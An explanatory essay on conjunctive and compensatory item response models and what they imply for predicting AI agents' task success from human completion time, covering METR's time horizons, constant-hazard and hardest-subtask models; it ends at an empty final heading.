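Analysts usually compare the two fitted models with an information criterion, a score that improves with closer fit but worsens with each extra parameter, since extra parameters let a model fit almost anything a little better. This penalty puts conjunctive models at a disadvantage. In Sympson's product model, an item with two components has two discriminations and two difficulties, while the compensatory version has two discriminations and one difficulty, a difference of 50 parameters on a 50-item test. Akaike's criterion, one of the most common, therefore favours the conjunctive model only if its log likelihood is more than 50 higher than the compensatory model's.

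DeMars (2016), in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*, simulated answers from the product model and from another model with limited compensation, which adds an interaction between the abilities. She then fitted both models and a compensatory one to each set of answers. The model ranked best by the information criteria was generally either the one that had generated the data or the compensatory model. None of the data came from the compensatory model, so the ranking was wrong whenever that model came first. A first-place ranking for the compensatory model on real data is therefore weak evidence that the skills compensate for one another.

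In her other results, the model that had generated the data estimated the chances of success most accurately, but all three models recovered people's abilities about equally well on average. The product model's estimates of item parameters had large errors for some items, even when that model had generated the data. The compensatory model is therefore often good enough for a rough ability score, but either model may give poor estimates of how hard each component is.

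### Who loses under the wrong model

The most drastic simplification is to fit a one-ability model to a test that requires two abilities. Ackerman (1987), in *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory*, did this with a 40-item test whose easy items mainly measured one ability and whose hard items mainly measured the other. He simulated 1,000 people at each of four correlations between the abilities, from 0 to 0.9, and simulated the same people's answers to a compensatory and a conjunctive version of the test. He then used two standard computer programs to estimate one ability per person.

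The results were similar for the two versions. When the two true abilities were uncorrelated, the single estimate correlated about 0.6 with each of them. When the true abilities correlated 0.9 with each other, the estimate's correlation with each rose to about 0.95. Ackerman found that the matched items differed mainly in regions where very few people would be, which is consistent with Spray and colleagues' calculations. His results also show that a good one-ability fit doesn't rule out a conjunctive test.

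In some of the fits, the single ability estimate also measured one mixture of skills near the bottom of its scale and a different mixture near the top. Ackerman sorted people by their estimates, divided them into 20 groups and calculated each group's average true abilities. Those averages would lie along a straight line if the estimate measured the same mixture everywhere. With one of the two programs, they followed a curve when the correlation was low. This happened with both compensatory and conjunctive data because it was caused by the way the test mixed difficulty with the type of skill.

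The estimated item difficulties for the conjunctive test were misleading in another way, since they correlated 0.99 with the true difficulty of one component but only about 0.4 with that of the other. Ackerman suggests this may be because the second component's difficulty varied little from item to item. A component that is about equally hard on every item can still cause many failures, but it would hardly affect how the items rank by difficulty.

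Fitting two abilities avoids some of these problems, but a model that adds the abilities together can still give the wrong scores to people who are high in one skill and low in the other. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) describes a 2018 simulation in which Buchholz and Hartig generated answers from a conjunctive model, with skills spread evenly across their range, and fitted a compensatory model. The fitted model substantially underestimated these people's stronger skill. Studies that reported only average errors had missed this.

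Tamano and colleagues explain how the error arises. Suppose a task involves finding a record, which is easy (difficulty −1), and writing a report, which is hard (difficulty 1). Most people near the average who fail do so at the writing, so for them the task mainly measures writing. A compensatory model matched to the task near the average has a weight of about 0.9 for writing and 0.3 for finding. Someone with an ability of −2 at finding and 2 at writing succeeds about 20% of the time, because they usually can't find the record, but the compensatory model predicts 44%.

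To account for the extra failures, the fitting procedure has to lower this person's estimated abilities. A one-logit drop in writing ability changes the prediction nearly three times as much as the same drop in finding ability, so the procedure mostly lowers the writing estimate, even though the person fails because they are bad at finding.

People with balanced skills can benefit slightly from a compensatory model. Because the model is fitted to both them and people with lopsided skills, it predicts too many successes for the lopsided people and, in some cases, too few for people near the middle of both scales. Those near the middle then do better than predicted, so their estimated skills go up.

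Tamano and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 120 problems and one million learners, whose two skills were uncorrelated. Of the problems, 100 required both skills, ten required only the first, and ten required only the second. The table gives the average error in the estimated skills, in standard deviations, for five groups of learners.

| True skill 1 | True skill 2 | Error in skill 1 | Error in skill 2 |
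|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | +0.02 | −0.44 |
| Highest quarter | Lowest quarter | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Highest quarter | Highest quarter | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Second-lowest quarter | Second-lowest quarter | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Lowest quarter | Lowest quarter | +0.17 | +0.16 |

An error of −0.44 would move a typical learner in the top quarter from about the 90th percentile to the 80th. The estimate of their weaker skill is almost exactly right. Some error would occur even with the correct model, because the estimates start from a prior that pulls them toward the average. But learners who are strong in both skills are underestimated by only about 0.05, so the prior can't explain most of the error.

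When skills are correlated, fewer people have lopsided skills, but those who do are still at a disadvantage. Tamano and colleagues give the example of an entrance exam, where even one such student would have good reason to object. The reported uncertainty in the item parameters doesn't show that the model is wrong. The usual formula assumes that the model is correct, and in their simulations its results differed by only about 0.3% to 1.5% on average from those of a formula that allows for the model being wrong.

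Always using a conjunctive model would also be risky. Tamano and colleagues expect the errors to reverse when a conjunctive model is fitted to compensatory data, so that people with uneven skills would get too high a score for their weaker skill. They say this needs further analysis and experiments.

### Skills that change

All of these studies assume that a person's abilities stay the same throughout the test. That assumption fails in an online course, where pupils get feedback after each question and learn from it. Tamano and Mochihashi extended the conjunctive model to this case, using a Q-matrix, supplied in advance, that lists the skills each question needs.

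Their method starts with a bell-shaped distribution over each learner's possible skill levels and updates it after every answer using the product model. Between questions, it lets the skills change through practice, forgetting and random variation. After the last answer, a backward pass uses later answers to revise earlier estimates. If a pupil starts getting every fractions question right on Thursday, for instance, Wednesday's estimate may go up too.

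The difficult step is updating the skill estimates after a response. Solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x takes skill with both fractions and equations. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of handling the fractions and a 50% chance of handling the equation, and gets the answer wrong. In such cases, the learner mishandles the equation 91% of the time and the fractions 18% of the time, sometimes both. If the two skill estimates are equally uncertain, a conjunctive model initially lowers the equations estimate five times as much as the fractions estimate. A compensatory model with equal weights would lower both equally.

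The updated distribution is no longer a bell curve, because a wrong answer could mean that either skill is low or that both are. Tracking the exact shape over hundreds of questions would be impractical, so Tamano and Mochihashi replace it after each answer with the closest bell curve, called a variational approximation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

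In their simulations, this method recovered the changing skills accurately, while a compensatory model that also allowed for change made large underestimation errors. Fixing every discrimination at 1, which reduces the product to Whitely's, was enough in most cases. But the simulated answers came from a conjunctive model, so the simulations test only whether the method works when its main assumption is true.

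### Comparisons on real answers

Tamano and Mochihashi also used 2009–2010 records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. The conjunctive and compensatory models gave different histories of the learners' skills, so the choice of model affects what a teacher would see. Unlike in a simulation, the learners' true skills are unknown, so the difference doesn't show which history is more accurate.

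In 2005, Simpson knew of only a handful of studies that had looked for conjunctive processing in tasks relevant to educational testing, including one on a law school admission test and another on high school biology. Previous attempts to estimate the variable-compensation model had worked only if every item had the same μ, so researchers could not tell which items were more conjunctive than others.

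Simpson let μ vary between the pattern-completion items in her British cohort data. She also compared the model with a purely compensatory one and a purely conjunctive one, partly on how well each described individual children's answers, but her abstract doesn't report which of the three did best. Even with her large sample, the model needs the restriction that both components of an item are equally hard. It therefore can't show that one component is harder than the other, though it can show that strength in one ability fails to make up for weakness in the other.

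## How well does task length predict agent success?

Conjunctive models are hard to fit, so they are worth using only if they predict better than simpler models. For AI agents, the obvious simpler model predicts success from human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. It needs only one number per task and one or two per agent, and no list of components.

### METR's logistic curve

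METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress using the time humans take to complete tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores every run.

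METR fits a separate curve for each agent:

logit(P) = intercept − slope × log₂(human time)

Each doubling of human time lowers the logit by the slope. If all agents had the same slope, this would be a Rasch model with difficulties based on human time instead of estimated from the table of results. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. It describes the amount of human work in a task, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work independently.

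METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on its software tasks at roughly 0.6, so doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a horizon of one hour then has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The slope also determines how much shorter a task must be for the agent's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so with a slope of 0.6 the human time has to halve 2.3 times, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be 38% as long. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

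### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model with one number per agent. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the rate of failure at a given point the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. It gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

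P = 0.5^(human time / half-life)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An analyst can treat an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute subtasks and get the same chance of success.

This is a very restricted conjunctive model, in which the number of components is proportional to task length and components of the same length are equally hard. The 50% horizon equals the half-life, and the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times as long, because 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8. METR's logistic curve gives that ratio only if its slope is about 0.85.

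For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two models predict:

| Human time | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

The two models' predictions differ most on long tasks. The constant-hazard model gives the agent almost no chance of success on an eight-hour task, while the logistic model gives it a chance of about one in seven. The predictions also differ at high reliability. The constant-hazard model predicts that this agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take humans 52 seconds, while the logistic model predicts the same success rate on tasks that take them 18 seconds.

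Ord drew his constant-hazard curve over METR's results for six agents and judged it to fit about as well overall as the logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord preferred the constant-hazard curve because it was simpler, but he had not run a formal comparison and said one was needed.

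### Why the failure rate seems to fall

Ord later dropped the idea. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. The evidence came from Weibull curves, which add one parameter to the constant-hazard model:

P = 0.5^((human time / horizon)^shape)

With a shape of 1, the hazard is constant, and with a shape below 1, it falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites estimates between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

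Such a curve can also arise without a falling hazard if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, a constant hazard would imply only 20% on two-hour tasks. The average curve flattens because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind of task.

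Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that constant hazards that differ between tasks could produce any logistic horizon curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Hazards that rise within each task could also produce such a curve. A curve with METR's average slope of 0.6 meets this condition, so it is no evidence about whether the agent's hazard falls.

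### Difficulty and human time on 228 tasks

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied how closely task difficulty follows task length, using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They started with METR's logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents, which had predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

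Their main model estimates a difficulty for each task and explains part of it:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It never falls, but it can rise steeply in some places and stay almost flat in others. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. The family effect allows a whole family to be harder or easier than expected from its human times, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Each agent has a single ability, which then sets its chance of success, as in the Rasch model.

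The fitted curve is close to a straight line for very short tasks and for long ones, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task is only slightly harder for an agent than a typical 2-minute one. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

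To test the model, Nguyen and Fithian split the families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a model fitted to the other four. Splitting by family kept the model from learning about a task from its near-copies. They scored the predictions on four measures, including held-out log loss (the average negative log probability that a model gives to outcomes it was not fitted on). They calculated each measure with three different weightings of the tasks, giving 12 scores. The spline model beat the straight line on all 12, and so did a simpler version without family or task effects.

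The gain came largely from six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the ones the flat stretch affects most. The curves almost coincide for the strongest agents, so METR's straight line is still a reasonable summary for them.

This test compares different ways of using length. When a whole family is held out, its family and task effects are unknown, so the model can use only human time to make predictions. The results therefore don't measure how much predictions could improve if the model also included the skills each task requires.

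Nguyen and Fithian also judge how informative human time is by whether it explains at least half of the variation in difficulty. By this standard, it does well over METR's full range of tasks but badly on those that take between 2 and 30 minutes. They add that the relationship is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than today's, which take people up to about 30 hours.

The researchers also estimated the agents' abilities with an ordinary item response model and rescaled them into minutes. The results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than the horizons from the researchers' own model did. METR's horizons may therefore work better as a measure of general ability than as a literal measure of how long a task an agent can do.

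### When repeated runs agree

Repeated runs give the clearest sign that task length doesn't fully determine an agent's chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, and the runs were independent, this should have happened in only about 60% of the groups.

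Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon makes five runs at each of many one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, all five runs will agree only 6% of the time. If it has a 95% chance on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest, it still succeeds half the time overall, but 77% of the sets will be unanimous. (The expected figure for METR's data is as high as 60% because many tasks are far from the agent's horizon. On one-minute tasks, this agent would succeed in all five runs 87% of the time.)

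The excess of unanimous sets is consistent with an agent whose chance of success varies a lot between tasks of the same length. This may be partly because some one-hour tasks are harder than others for every agent, which a Rasch model would capture with one difficulty per task.

A single difficulty per task can't capture agents with different strengths, where one agent always solves a task that an equally able agent always fails. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by letting an agent's runs at the same task be more alike than its ability and the task's difficulty imply. We can't tell from the 83% figure how much of the agreement comes from such differences. Even if much of it does, that wouldn't by itself favor a conjunctive model, because a compensatory model with two abilities could also produce agents with different strengths.

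Runs may also succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a fault that affects every run launched on the same afternoon. Zhao compared pairs of METR runs launched at about the same time with pairs launched separately, and found no clear difference in how often both succeeded. However, the test would usually miss a modest effect.

Repeated runs also allow a better test of constant hazard. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since both require two hours of work without a failure. This holds even if half-lives differ between tasks, provided the mix of half-lives is the same at every task length. In METR's newer data, for the median of 20 models, succeeding twice at a task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.6 times as long.

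That is the opposite of what a falling hazard predicts. Either agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or the difficulty of tasks rises faster than their human time. The evidence is shaky, though. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were expert estimates rather than measurements, the newer data no longer ruled out constant hazard for any of the ten strongest models. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation.

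### Tasks where length predicts little

METR's software tasks suit a length-based model better than some other tasks do. METR tried the same method on other benchmarks and set a minimum slope of 0.25 per doubling of task length, below which it considers a time horizon meaningless. Video understanding fell below that minimum. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes.

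Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects a question about a long video takes no more steps than one about a short video. But these tests used the length of the footage, not the time a person would take, and someone who can skip through an hour-long video doesn't need an hour to answer a question about it.

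LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, is at the other extreme. Human time predicts success there even better than on METR's own tasks. METR attributes this to the hard problems being harder in ways other than length. If so, human time can predict success well without length being the cause of failure. A programming problem may take people hours because it needs one difficult idea, and an agent may fail it for the same reason.

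Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a weak relationship between task length and success across a much wider range of work. They tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations. Workers with experience of each task estimated how long it takes and rated the responses. A response counted as a success if a manager could use it without edits, and 60% of responses did.

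Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the logit of success by 0.27, enough to take a 60% chance down to 53%. METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling amounts to about 2.0 per tenfold increase, which would take the same 60% chance down to 17%. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's data, they got 1.08 per tenfold increase, which is lower than METR's slope but still four times the 0.27.

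The slope also varied between job families, and in 11 of 22 it was indistinguishable from zero. Some of those families had little data, but healthcare practitioners had over 5,000 ratings and a slope of 0.06. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, which should be the closest to METR's tasks, the slope was only 0.29.

Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap with METR. METR's shortest tasks don't seem to explain it either, since dropping them barely changed the slope in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues think a more likely reason is that the tasks differ, since METR's are mostly technical problems with definite answers. The format of their prompts may also matter. The prompts supplied all the relevant information and asked for at most 700 words,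 so the models skipped some of the work that makes a task long for a person, such as finding the information.

Horizons become misleading when the slope is this shallow. An improvement of 0.27 logits multiplies the horizon by ten in the data from Mertens and colleagues, but by only about 1.4 with METR's average slope. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

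The evidence from computer use is more mixed. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that an agent must complete using desktop applications and websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Length does matter on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any task over 163 minutes.

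However, short tasks were not always easy. XLANG Lab called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available partial credit on it, and easy if they averaged more than 70%.

| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57% |
| Over 2 hours | 76% |

Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents. The percentages imply that there were only nine tasks this short, so this is weak evidence, but the recorded failures suggest why task length can be a poor predictor of success. In one booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving around the screen. Closing it adds almost nothing to a person's time, but it can stop an agent that works from screenshots from finishing the task, because the agent clicks where the pop-up was in the last screenshot and misses.

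### Inferring human time from difficulty

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reverse the usual prediction and estimate human time from agents' results. Timing skilled people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no such data. The method first fits an item response model with a difficulty and a discrimination for each task, using results from several benchmarks together. It then draws a straight line through the METR tasks, for which human times are available:

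log(human time) = intercept + slope × difficulty

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute task should take a person nearly two hours. The line also gives an estimated human time for any other task based on its difficulty.

Liu and colleagues checked the estimates on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that records how long the first human team took to solve each one. For 92% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice the recorded time. The line explained only 45% of the variation. The check also left out challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. On a software benchmark that sorts its tasks into four bands of human time, the estimates matched the bands better than guesses by two language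 models that had read the task descriptions.

This is good evidence that difficulty and human time rise together over a wide range. But METR's tasks take humans anywhere from a second to many hours, and over such a range even a rough relationship can explain most of the variation. A straight line also hides the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for agents, we can't tell from an agent's results whether a task takes a human 2 minutes or 30.

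BRIDGE's estimates also can't be used to test whether length predicts success, because they are difficulties converted into minutes. If a moving pop-up made a 10-minute booking task three units harder for agents than other 10-minute tasks, BRIDGE would estimate the human time at nearly two hours. A length-based model would then appear to predict the agents' failures.

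## When does the hardest component outweigh length?

A task's length and its hardest component both affect the product of its components' chances of success, so one formula can show how much each contributes. The derivation below is original, as are the worked examples unless they cite a source.

### Adding up the odds of failure

Take the product model with a single ability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per component:

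−ln(P) = ln(1 + exp(difficulty₁ − ability)) + ln(1 + exp(difficulty₂ − ability)) + …

When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x. If the agent is likely to succeed at every component, then

−ln(P) ≈ exp(difficulty₁ − ability) + exp(difficulty₂ − ability) + …

Each term is the odds of failing at one component. An agent with a 97% chance of completing a step has odds of failure of about 0.031. Over 20 such steps the odds add up to 0.62, and exp(−0.62) and 0.97^20 are both about 54%.

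Every term contains the same ability, so the component difficulties combine into one difficulty for the whole task:

task difficulty = ln(exp(difficulty₁) + exp(difficulty₂) + …)

P ≈ exp(−exp(task difficulty − ability))

This combination, known as log-sum-exp, behaves like a softened maximum. The task's difficulty is at least that of its hardest component and at most ln K above it, where K is the number of components. With 20 components, ln K is 3.0. The difficulty reaches the upper limit when all components are equally hard and is near the lower limit when one is much harder than the rest.

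A component 3 logits harder than the others adds about 20 times as much to the sum as an ordinary component, since exp(3) ≈ 20. For a capable agent, adding that component to a task lowers the chance of success about as much as adding 20 ordinary ones.

If all the components are equally hard and their number is proportional to human time, the result is the constant-hazard model. This table shows what an agent then needs to have a 50% chance of completing the whole task.

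| Components | Chance needed on each | Ability needed above each component's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 93.3% | 2.63 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 4.97 |

Each further tenfold increase costs about 2.3 logits, which is ln(10).

Samejima's logistic positive exponent model treats the components of an item as equal. It raises one logistic curve to a power that roughly corresponds to the number of steps. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to a computing exam that 648 people took. The exam showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and the examinee had to accept or reject each one. An item ended after its last correct option, and examinees failed it if they made any wrong judgment. The number of judgments an item required therefore varied at random, which makes the exam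 an experiment on length.

For items with a single correct option, examinees succeeded 64% of the time when that option came first, 49% when it came second, 37% when it came third and 31% when it came fourth. Samejima's model fitted better than one that gave each version of an item its own difficulty and discrimination. But the average exponent only tripled, from 0.62 for one judgment to 1.82 for four, rather than quadrupling. Recognising the right answer may be harder than rejecting a wrong one. If so, even these short tasks have components of unequal difficulty.

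### Between the product and the minimum

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula that runs from averaging to the weakest link:

logit(P) = constant − (1/τ) × ln(average of exp(−τ × marginₖ))

Here a margin is the amount by which an agent's ability exceeds what the task requires. When τ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins, so strengths make up for weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts.

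Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 and estimated eight broad capabilities for six AI systems. At that value the formula contains the same exponentials as the sum above, but it averages them. Adding components as hard as the existing ones therefore doesn't change the prediction. Averaging may suit a handful of broad capabilities, but it can't describe how a 20-step task gets harder when it grows to 40 steps.

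Their choice of τ also isn't evidence about how real tasks behave. They simulated 20 agents with known capabilities and checked how well the method recovered them at different values of τ. For the capability it recovered worst, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 with averaging and 0.76 with τ at 1. But each simulation used the same rule to produce the answers and to analyse them, so the results show only that the method can work if the rule is right. Prunty and colleagues leave testing the rule on real tasks to future work.

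### Two tasks with the same success rate

An agent completes a 20-step task 54% of the time if it has a 97% chance of success on each step, or if it has a 99.9% chance on 19 steps and a 55% chance on the other.

| Change | 20 equal steps | 19 easy steps and one hard one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% |
| Ability 1 logit higher | 80% | 76% |
| Ability 2 logits lower | 2% | 12% |
| Twice as many ordinary steps | 30% | 53% |
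| Twice as many steps of every kind | 30% | 29% |

A general improvement in ability raises success on both tasks by about the same amount, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of task. Improving a single step is more informative. Increasing the 55% step to 90% raises success on the second task to 88%, while increasing any one step of the first task to 99.9% raises success on that task only to 56%.

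The log-sum-exp approximation works well for the first task, but for the second it gives 43% instead of 54%. It relies on every step being likely to succeed, and one step in the second task has only a 55% chance. The exact product is therefore better for fitting a conjunctive model, while the approximation is useful for understanding it.

The approximation also fails for weak agents. When a component's difficulty is far above an agent's ability, ln(1 + exp(difficulty − ability)) is close to difficulty − ability, so the total is close to the sum of these differences rather than the sum of their exponentials. A component 3 logits harder than the rest then adds only about 3 more to the total than each of the others does.

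| Agent's chance on an ordinary component | Ordinary components that one 3 logits harder is worth |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 19 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 73% | 7 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 12% | 2 |

This is why the weaker agent in the example does so much worse on the 20 equal steps. The hardest component matters most, relative to the number of components, for agents that find most of the task easy. These are also the agents with a realistic chance of completing long tasks, since an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of 20 steps has about a one in a million chance of passing them all.

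### Why a length trend can't settle the question

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but a longer task also has more chances to include a very hard step. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found that the success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest. It cautions that length may not be the cause, since longer tasks can also need more searching or have stricter safety constraints.

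Even a perfect length trend would not show whether the hardest component outweighs length. Suppose that about 6.5% of all steps have a 55% chance of success and the rest have a 99.9% chance, scattered at random across tasks, so that the average chance per step is 97%. Averaged over many tasks, an agent then completes 54% of 20-step tasks and 30% of 40-step tasks, exactly as if every step had a 97% chance. But the hard steps cause nearly all of the failures, and longer tasks fail more often mainly because they contain more hard steps. About 26% of the 20-step tasks contain no hard step, compared with 7% of the 40-step tasks.

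The same holds for any mixture of step difficulties, as long as the steps vary independently, because the average of the product then equals the product of the averages. Ord also noted that a constant hazard doesn't require subtasks of equal difficulty.

Repeated runs do distinguish equal steps from scattered hard steps. With equal steps, an agent succeeds twice in a row at a 20-step task 30% of the time, as often as it succeeds once at a 40-step task. With scattered hard steps, it succeeds twice in a row 38% of the time, because it keeps doing well on tasks without a hard step. This is as often as it succeeds once at a 32-step task, which is only 1.6 times as long.

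The match with the ratio Zhao found in METR's newer data is partly luck, since other mixtures would give ratios anywhere between 1 and 2. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths, for example by having them repeatedly attempt only the first part, then a longer part. If one step causes the failures, the success rate should drop sharply once the attempted part includes that step.

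### Hilton's hardest-subtask model

Jacob Hilton built a model in which only the hardest subtask matters. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he gives each subtask a random difficulty. A longer task has more draws, so its highest one tends to be higher. The agent also gets a number of draws, which represents its ability, and succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest. Since the highest of all the draws is equally likely to be any of them,

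P = agent's draws / (agent's draws + task's draws)

An agent with 60 draws has a 50% chance on a task with 60 subtasks and a 33% chance on one with 120. If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, the agent's chance of success follows METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of that time. Hilton ran METR's code and got slopes between 0.49 and 0.78 for 14 AI models, with an average of about 0.6. He suggests that errors in the human times could explain why most of the slopes are slightly shallower than predicted.

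That is a good result for a model that doesn't estimate the slope from the data. But Zhao proved that constant hazards can produce the same curve if they differ between tasks, so its shape doesn't support the hardest-subtask explanation over an accumulation of small risks.

Hilton acknowledged that his model leaves out failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face the subtasks one by one, each with its own chance of success. He expected this model's two extremes to be equal subtasks and a single decisive one, but wasn't sure what distribution it would create.

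### How rare are very hard components?

Much of the answer comes from statistical physics. The random energy model, a simple model of disordered materials, also involves a sum of exponentials of random numbers, and physicists have worked out when the few largest terms dominate it.

Suppose that very hard components become rarer at a steady rate as difficulty increases, which statisticians call an exponential tail. Each extra logit of difficulty makes a component count for 2.7 times as much in the sum. With a rate of 2, each extra logit also makes components exp(2), or 7.4, times rarer, so the hardest ones are too rare to matter much in a long task, and the number of components determines its difficulty. With a rate of 0.5, each extra logit makes components only 1.6 times rarer, so a few very hard ones outweigh all the ordinary ones. The change between these two cases comes at a rate of 1,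 where each extra logit makes components 2.7 times rarer, exactly offsetting their greater weight.

Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*, proved the results behind this argument for very large numbers of terms. Applied to task components, they give:

| Tail rate | Hardest component's share of the sum in a very long task | Extra task difficulty per tenfold increase in components |
|---|---|---|
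| 2 | Close to zero | 2.3 logits |
| 0.5 | 63% on average | 4.6 logits |

In both cases task difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of components, so a plot of difficulty against log length would show a straight line, which is steeper when the hardest component dominates. But to interpret the slope, an analyst would need to know how the ability scale relates to success on single components and how human time relates to the number of components.

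Even when the hardest component dominates, the others still affect the chance of success. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008), a review of sums and extreme values, points out that the sum and its largest term then grow at the same rate but have different distributions. With a tail rate of 0.5, the other components contribute 37% of the sum on average, so the weakest-link rule would predict too many successes.

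If component difficulties follow a bell curve, the hard end thins out faster. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) summarises the classic result, which has a similar changeover. For K components, the hardest ones dominate if the standard deviation of the difficulties, in logits, exceeds √(2 ln K). That threshold is about 2.4 logits for 20 components and 3.7 for 1,000, although the formula is exact only for very large numbers of components. For a given standard deviation, the hardest components therefore dominate in short tasks, but the number of components matters more in long ones.

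### Agents with different weaknesses

When a task's components draw on different abilities, the task no longer has a single difficulty, because the abilities can't be factored out of the sum over components. Suppose a task requires finding a record and writing a report, each with a difficulty of 0. One agent has an ability of 2 at finding and 5 at writing, and another has the reverse. Both complete the task 87% of the time. If the record becomes one logit harder to find, the first agent's chance of completing the task falls to 73%, but the second's falls only to 86%.

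It is unclear how often agents differ in this way. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning puzzles, found that the hard steps in one puzzle often depended on the model. But Prunty and colleagues found that all six systems had similar profiles, generally strongest in knowledge and language and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and the next-best system scored 2.37, so planning could be the hardest component of a task for the other systems but not for Gemini.

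### Retries and alternative routes

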